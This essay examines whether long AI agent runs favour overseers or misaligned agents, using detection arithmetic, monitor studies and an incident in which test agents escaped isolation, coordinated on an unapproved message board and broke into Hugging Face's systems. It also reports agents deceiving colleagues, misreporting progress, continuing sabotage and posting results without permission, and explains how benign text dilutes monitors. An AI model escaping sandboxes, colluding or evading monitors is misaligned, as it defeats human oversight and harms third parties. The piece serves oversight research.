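The measure counts messages, but a reviewer needs time. A flag is useful only if

> time of the flag + time to respond < time of the harm

A flag at message 67 in the theft example would earn full credit but leave only one message in which to act. For hidden malicious instructions, the median window was two messages long. The action-judging monitor raised 95% of its first flags inside the window, but an agent could get through two messages in seconds, so only an automatic block would be fast enough to act on the flag.

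### The Hugging Face incident

The July incident shows how these delays can add up with real agents. OpenAI was running agents through difficult cybersecurity tests, with reduced safeguards and in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. The agents got out and, while looking for ways to pass the tests, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come from OpenAI's post and its technical report.

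| Date in 2026 | Event | Time from the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an unapproved message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | About six weeks before |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | 14 days before |
| 5 July | A second alert leads OpenAI to take the affected service offline, and tests resume on 7 July | 6 days before |
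| 11 July | Agents first break into Hugging Face's production systems | – |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident | 5 days after |
| 19 July | Unusual activity on OpenAI's own network triggers an alert | 8 days after |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the incident and tells Hugging Face | 9 days after |

Once the agents could run their own code on one Hugging Face machine, they needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access across several groups of machines. A review the next morning would have been too late to prevent that. The alert that started the investigation came from the agents' activity inside OpenAI's network. If they had left that network alone, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face. OpenAI halted the active tests soon after investigating the alert, but the remaining work with that family of models was not reported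 shut down until 23 July, and staff found one more version still running on 29 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents the alert of 27 June as a missed warning. In hindsight it was, and OpenAI agrees that some early signals should have led to a faster response. The mistake is understandable because an agent in a hacking test is supposed to behave like a hacker, so the alert resembled the authorised security work behind many of Snowflake's false alarms. The monitor had worked, and the responders had traced the activity to the test and the message board, but they had no rule to stop whenever agents secretly worked together. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident also didn't know how significant the message board was, although another team had seen an agent using it in May.

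OpenAI has since required monitoring of agents' reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, a run continued unless somebody decided to stop it. The new rule might not have changed the decision in June, however, because staff had already found an explanation they considered acceptable. OpenAI also plans to define in advance which behaviour requires escalation and who can stop a run or approve its restart, which addresses that problem more directly.

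OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, and it would have left ample time for a 30-minute review. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident and improving its monitors' recall for that kind of behaviour in its retrospective reviews. It also doesn't say how many false pages the same monitors would have raised in those weeks. That number would affect how seriously a tired responder took the real page.

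The volume of material would also have been a problem. METR (2026), which investigated the agents' behaviour with the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files through the message board, and that 700 of the agents joined the attack. At one minute each, reading the messages and files would take a person 29 working weeks. The three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They received about 1,300 agent transcripts (Greenblatt, 2026). Even if all three worked eight hours on each of those days, they had less than seven minutes on site per transcript.

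If a monitor had raised a separate alert for each of the 1,200 agents, reviewing them all at 15 minutes each would have taken 300 hours. A responder with 30 minutes would have finished two before having to decide. Grouping the alerts by the service that all the agents were using would have produced one alert about 1,200 agents, which is much harder to dismiss as a single agent doing its test.

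## Judging whether longer runs favour the overseer or the agent

During the weeks of testing before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents had many chances to get out of their test environment, and OpenAI received two alerts that it could have acted on. A single long run can help both the agent and the overseer in the same way, so there are serious arguments that longer runs favour either one.

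The argument that longer runs favour a misaligned agent has four premises:

1. A longer run gives the agent more opportunities to do harm.
2. It surrounds each harmful step with more harmless text.
3. Monitors miss more harm when there is more harmless text around it.
4. The agent can do more damage before anyone reviews the run.

The argument that longer runs favour the overseer has three:

1. A longer run produces more evidence of how the agent behaves.
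2. A plan that needs many steps gives the overseer a chance to catch it at each one.
3. Such a plan has to leave traces in more places, such as files, accounts and notes.

Both arguments could be right, because the first is mainly about a single harmful act and the second is about an agent that keeps misbehaving. As runs get longer, an overseer could become worse at catching any one harmful act but better at catching an agent that commits many.

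### How far the premises hold

An agent has more opportunities to misbehave in a longer run, but it has just as many if the same work is split into short runs. Suppose an agent misbehaves at one step in 10,000. The chance that it misbehaves at least once is about 5% in a run of 500 steps and 39% in a run of 5,000. The chance is also 39% across ten separate runs of 500 steps. A single long run does give the agent more time to keep trying when something blocks it. OpenAI's long-running model needed an hour to get past the restrictions in its way, and a shorter run would have ended before it succeeded.

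Harmless text weakens monitors, as Martin and Roger found, but the size of the effect varies widely. In tests for an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's monitor caught 87% of the attempts in a small set of hard cases, 63% with 200,000 harmless tokens before them, and 32% with another 200,000 after. On a different set, it caught 87% whether 200,000 or 400,000 tokens came first. Anthropic notes that it calls the monitor many times during a transcript, so a harmful step is often near the end of what the monitor reads.

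The damage an agent can do before review depends on how long the review is delayed. If a monitor pauses the run within ten minutes of the agent starting to cause harm, the agent has at most ten minutes to do damage, whether the run lasts an hour or ten days. The length of the run affects this damage only if the review waits for the run to end.

The overseer's premise that plans with more steps are easier to notice is true, but a longer run does not necessarily contain a longer plan. If a monitor has an independent 10% chance of noticing each step of a plan, it notices a four-step plan 34% of the time and a 20-step plan 88% of the time. The timber fraud takes four steps whether the run has 500 steps or 5,000.

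Longer runs don't necessarily leave more traces either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions changed anything outside the agent. The waiting added a lot of text but no new traces, although the renamed account was still there to find at the end.

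### The same harm under two budgets

The comparison below assumes that the monitor reads randomly chosen steps and recognises every harmful one. It also assumes that the monitor can detect the plan from any one of its four steps, which would require a wide view.

| Run and budget | One harmful step | A four-step plan | 1% of steps harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 steps, 250 checked | 50% | 94% | 97% |
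| 5,000 steps, 250 checked | 5% | 19% | 92% |
| 5,000 steps, 2,500 checked | 50% | 94% | over 99.9% |

The chance of detecting a single harmful step depends only on the share of the run that the monitor reads. If the budget is fixed at 250 checks, making the run ten times as long cuts that chance to a tenth, but if the budget grows in proportion to the run, length makes no difference. The four-step plan follows the same pattern, because it has four steps however long the run is.

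When 1% of steps are harmful, detection depends much more on the number of checks than on the length of the run. A sample of 250 steps contains 2.5 harmful ones on average in either run. Detection falls from 97% in the shorter run to 92% in the longer one, and would still be about 92% in a run of 50,000 steps. With the proportional budget, the sample from the longer run contains 25 harmful steps on average, so the longer run favours the overseer.

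So whether rare harm is harder to find in a longer run depends on the monitoring budget, and whether the extra length also helps the overseer depends on the form of the harm. It helps when the longer run contains more harmful steps. If 1% of steps are harmful, a 5,000-step run contains 50 of them and a 500-step run only 5. If an agent took just 5 harmful steps in 5,000, a sample of 250 steps would catch it only 23% of the time.

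If people do the checking at a minute per step, the proportional budget of 2,500 checks takes about 42 hours, compared with about four hours for 250 checks. A model can read all 5,000 steps cheaply, but it is then much less realistic to assume perfect recognition.

### What a plan needs in order to last

The timber fraud takes more than a week, and a model has no memory of a run between calls except what the harness gives it. The plan therefore has to be in the agent's context, its notes or the firm's files, and a monitor may be able to read all of these.

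When a run outgrows the context window, some harnesses replace the older steps with a summary, so the agent can only continue a plan that is in the summary. Anthropic argues that this limits how long an agent can pursue a complex plan, even within one session, because a monitor or an employee might read the summary. The agent could write the plan in code, but Anthropic considered the risk low because recent models often struggled to write codes that a monitor couldn't decipher.

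The argument is weaker than it first appears. A plan can sometimes continue without a separate record of it, since the firm's own records can hold part of it. Once the false delivery is on record, even an honest agent that finds the invoice will probably pay it. An agent with a lasting aim might also work out the next step from the files, without having left itself notes.

Harm done in pursuit of the assigned task needs no extra memory either, since the harness normally keeps the task in the agent's context. Several of the real incidents so far were of this kind. OpenAI's model sought private solutions because it was trying to solve its assigned problem. Anthropic found that when its models broke into real systems during security tests, they were trying to solve the exercises throughout. A monitor has to compare the agent's methods with what the user allowed, because such a transcript contains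 no secret aim to find.

An agent can carry out diffuse sabotage without remembering a plan. To underprice the jobs, it needs only a disposition to charge too little whenever an easy chance comes up. In Anthropic's analysis of the same problem in safety research, each act could be very simple, but the model would have to do it very often to have much effect. Anthropic thinks sabotage on that scale would be noticeable, because its researchers pay close attention to the quality of the model's work.

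This is plausible for severe sabotage, but the company rates its monitoring as only weak protection here. It also expects that selective underperformance on a priority project would probably not more than quadruple the time needed to implement an experiment correctly. A delay close to that size would be a serious harm if it went undetected.

The agent's lack of a plan does help the overseer in one way. Under the square-root law, sabotage can stay hidden in ever longer runs only if its rate falls as the runs grow. An agent that takes easy chances as they come has no reason to slow down, so the harm grows in proportion to the length of the run, and the evidence grows faster than the noise. If the overseer knows the honest error rate, this is the clearest case in which longer runs favour the overseer.

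### Passing and lasting misalignment

A disposition may not be present all the time. Anthropic's report describes coherent misalignment, in which a single, broadly consistent misaligned agent influences most of what the model does, even when its behaviour looks fine. It also describes context-dependent misalignment, in which certain situations trigger misaligned behaviour and the model may be genuinely well behaved in all others. Anthropic treats these as ends of a spectrum, and suggests that a model's place on it is roughly the share of possible inputs that would trigger misaligned processing.

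*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes case studies in which frontier models sabotaged code and assisted fraud. These cases suggest that a situation can lead a model to misbehave, but they do not show how common such misconduct is in ordinary work or how long it would last.

Even a passing state could sustain a long plan within one run. The plan needs the state at every stage, and the state ends when the context changes, but the context may not change enough to end it. If an alarming email triggered the state, the harness usually includes that email in the record it gives the model at every later step. The state could then last until the end of the run, or until a summary leaves the email out.

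An agent's own earlier behaviour can have a similar effect. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models manage a simulated investment fund. The models were told to maximise profit, but messages during the run pressed them to favour companies with low emissions. All except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the profit goal for 30 steps.

The researchers then had the other models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In another test, a model pursued profit for 15 steps and was then told to minimise emissions instead. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to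 switch.

The models date from 2025 or earlier, the runs in these two tests lasted 40 steps or fewer, and the drift was not a hidden plan. Anthropic reports a more worrying result from an outside partner, which gave models a research transcript that already contained small acts of sabotage. An early version of Mythos Preview was more than twice as likely as Claude Opus 4.6 to actively continue the sabotage. So the claim that a passing state can't last looks weak within a single run.

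A new run normally starts with a fresh context, so a state triggered in one run can shape later ones only if it influences what they contain, or if the same trigger keeps turning up. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that such influence could spread through shared code, memory files or the internet. Its example of a trait spreading this way is the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. It also argues that an agent with an ambitious long-term goal would have a reason to pass the goal on, since more agents would then work toward it.

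Redwood Research and Anthropic agree that Mythos Preview was not good enough at long-term planning and stealth to spread a serious goal without being noticed fairly quickly, but Redwood Research expects that limitation to disappear soon. Its case is persuasive as a warning, but the Grok example involved conspicuous public posts, so it is weak evidence on whether a careful agent could spread a goal unnoticed.

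Temporary misalignment also makes testing before release less useful, because the tests may never include the trigger. In one exercise, Anthropic trained a model to write flawed code only after several sessions with the same memory file. The company's audit missed the model, but its monitoring detected the harmful behaviour. The overseer may have another advantage over an agent whose aim ends with its current task. Redwood Research notes that such an agent can't wait for a better moment, so it may take more risks.

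Pooling suspicion scores across runs works poorly against a temporary state. If the trigger appears in one run out of 100, averaging over all the runs shrinks the shift in scores to a hundredth of its size. The overseer would then need 10,000 times as many steps to get the same separation. Summing the scores within each run avoids this dilution, provided the state lasts for much of the run.

### Whether agents stay coherent over long runs

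How long a state or plan can last also depends on how well agents keep to any aim over thousands of steps. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) measured drift over more than 100,000 tokens and found that every agent tended to drift more in long, demanding tasks under pressure. Agents became more likely to copy patterns from the transcript as it grew. The newer models that Menon and colleagues tested resisted similar pressure much better, but over only 30 steps.

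*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's errors into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which differs between attempts. Longer sequences of reasoning and actions consistently made the errors more incoherent, meaning variance made up more of the total. Smarter models weren't consistently more coherent. On this evidence, an advanced system that fails at a complex task will probably fail inconsistently rather than by pursuing a stable goal.

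If honest errors in long agent runs are scattered, errors that all point the same way should stand out more. But scattered errors also make suspicion scores noisier. If the standard deviation of the scores for honest steps doubles, the overseer needs four times as many steps to detect the same shift in the average score.

Wang, Wen and colleagues traced 95 failed runs to the point where the error entered. In the 88 runs from their main source, the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through and became visible a median of about two-thirds of the run later. An observation or message that contradicted the error appeared in time in 68 of the 95 runs (72%), but agents acted on it in only seven. In 29 runs, an agent or a checking tool detected a problem, but no response fully removed the error. Agents typically changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it.

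This is hopeful for an overseer, because an error that entered 18% of the way through a 5,000-step run would leave a monitor about 4,100 steps to find it. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent model reading the evidence the agents ignored could have addressed 74% of the cases, but nobody reran the agents with such a model. Claude, a language model, made the annotations, and the study reports no human check of them beyond a comparison with existing labels. The runs were also short, with medians of 33 and 9 steps in the two largest groups.

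The 74% looks high beside the results in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. The best of six leading models identified the first mistake in only 27% of coding runs and 32% of computer-use runs, and accuracy fell as runs got longer. A judge might detect that something is wrong without finding where it began, but the overseer would then have much less to act on.

The same study found that after a first mistake, agents went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of runs. In about 43% of the failed runs, the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point. Diffuse sabotage would probably look much like this, so an overseer can't treat gradual failure as a sign of sabotage.

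Findings about honest errors may not apply to deliberate plans, and the difference could favour either the overseer or the agent. Honest errors last because the agent doesn't notice them, but an agent with a harmful plan keeps choosing to follow it and has a reason to avoid leaving evidence. Transcripts of deliberate harm may therefore contain contradicting evidence less often than 72% of the time. But the mistakes that ruin honest work could also ruin a harmful plan. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes how later steps in a long task depend on earlier ones while the options for recovery shrink. If each of 20 necessary steps succeeds 95% of the time, the whole plan succeeds only 36% of the time.

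In a test that comes closer to deliberate concealment, Anthropic told models to keep a password secret and had an AI investigator try to extract it over long conversations. None of the recent models reliably kept it secret, which suggests that prolonged questioning favours the overseer. But ordinary work doesn't include such questioning, and Anthropic couldn't rule out that a model had deliberately done badly on the test.

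The evidence about incoherence may also become outdated quickly. Wang and colleagues studied only failures, and an agent that succeeds at a task lasting many hours has kept to its aim well enough to finish. A model that can work for days on a geometry problem has much of the persistence that a long harmful plan would need, so an overseer shouldn't count on agents losing track of their plans.

### What would shift the balance

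The monitor's budget is the easiest factor for the overseer to change. If the number of checks grows with the run, a rare harmful step is no harder to catch in a long run than in a short one, provided the monitor would recognise the step when it checked it. The earlier cost estimates showed that this doesn't have to raise the monitor's cost relative to the agent's.

A reliable benign baseline matters most for diffuse sabotage, and it takes more steps to establish because errors cluster. In the coding runs of *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. If each step depends only on the one before, 5,000 steps provide about as much evidence about the error rate as 2,300 independent steps. For computer use, where the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%, they provide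 about as much as 1,500. An overseer who treated the steps as independent would underestimate how much honest runs vary and raise too many false alarms.

Discovering an attack late is much more useful when the agent's actions can be reversed. Anthropic's monitoring relies partly on the idea that a model that attacks once would usually attack again, because it would decide on each opportunity roughly independently. The company calculates that even at the attack rate most likely to produce exactly one attack, the model would attack either never or at least twice about 63% of the time. But more than half of those cases involve no attack. If the model attacks at least once at that rate, the chance that it attacks again is only about 42%.

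Longer runs improve the overseer's odds of catching misbehaviour if the agent's rate of misbehaviour per step stays the same. Suppose an agent misbehaves once per 1,000 steps on average. Among runs with any misbehaviour, 23% of 500-step runs and 97% of 5,000-step runs contain more than one instance. The overseer then has more than one chance to catch the agent, and if the harm is reversible, catching one instance may be enough to find and undo the rest.

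Many harmful actions can't be undone. A safety audit in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* found 65 unsafe actions, 75% of them irreversible. Many came late in long runs, when agents deleted files or freed other resources to keep going. An overseer can make some of these reversible in advance, for example by keeping deleted files for a week or delaying large payments by a day. Published information is harder to take back. When OpenAI's long-running model posted its benchmark results without permission, the company quickly closed the submission, but six later record-setting entries cited it.

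Links between runs and agents can help the overseer or the agent, depending on who can see them. Anthropic expects that if a large piece of harmful information reached hundreds of copies of a model over a few days, at least one employee would probably come across it. Information that passes between only a few agents is easier to miss, especially when they belong to different companies. One of the six entries came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which a third company, Prime Intellect, was testing on the same benchmark. According to OpenAI, Opus found the unauthorised submission, used its discoveries and credited it. Because this happened through a public website, a monitor that read only one company's transcripts could have seen only one side of the connection.
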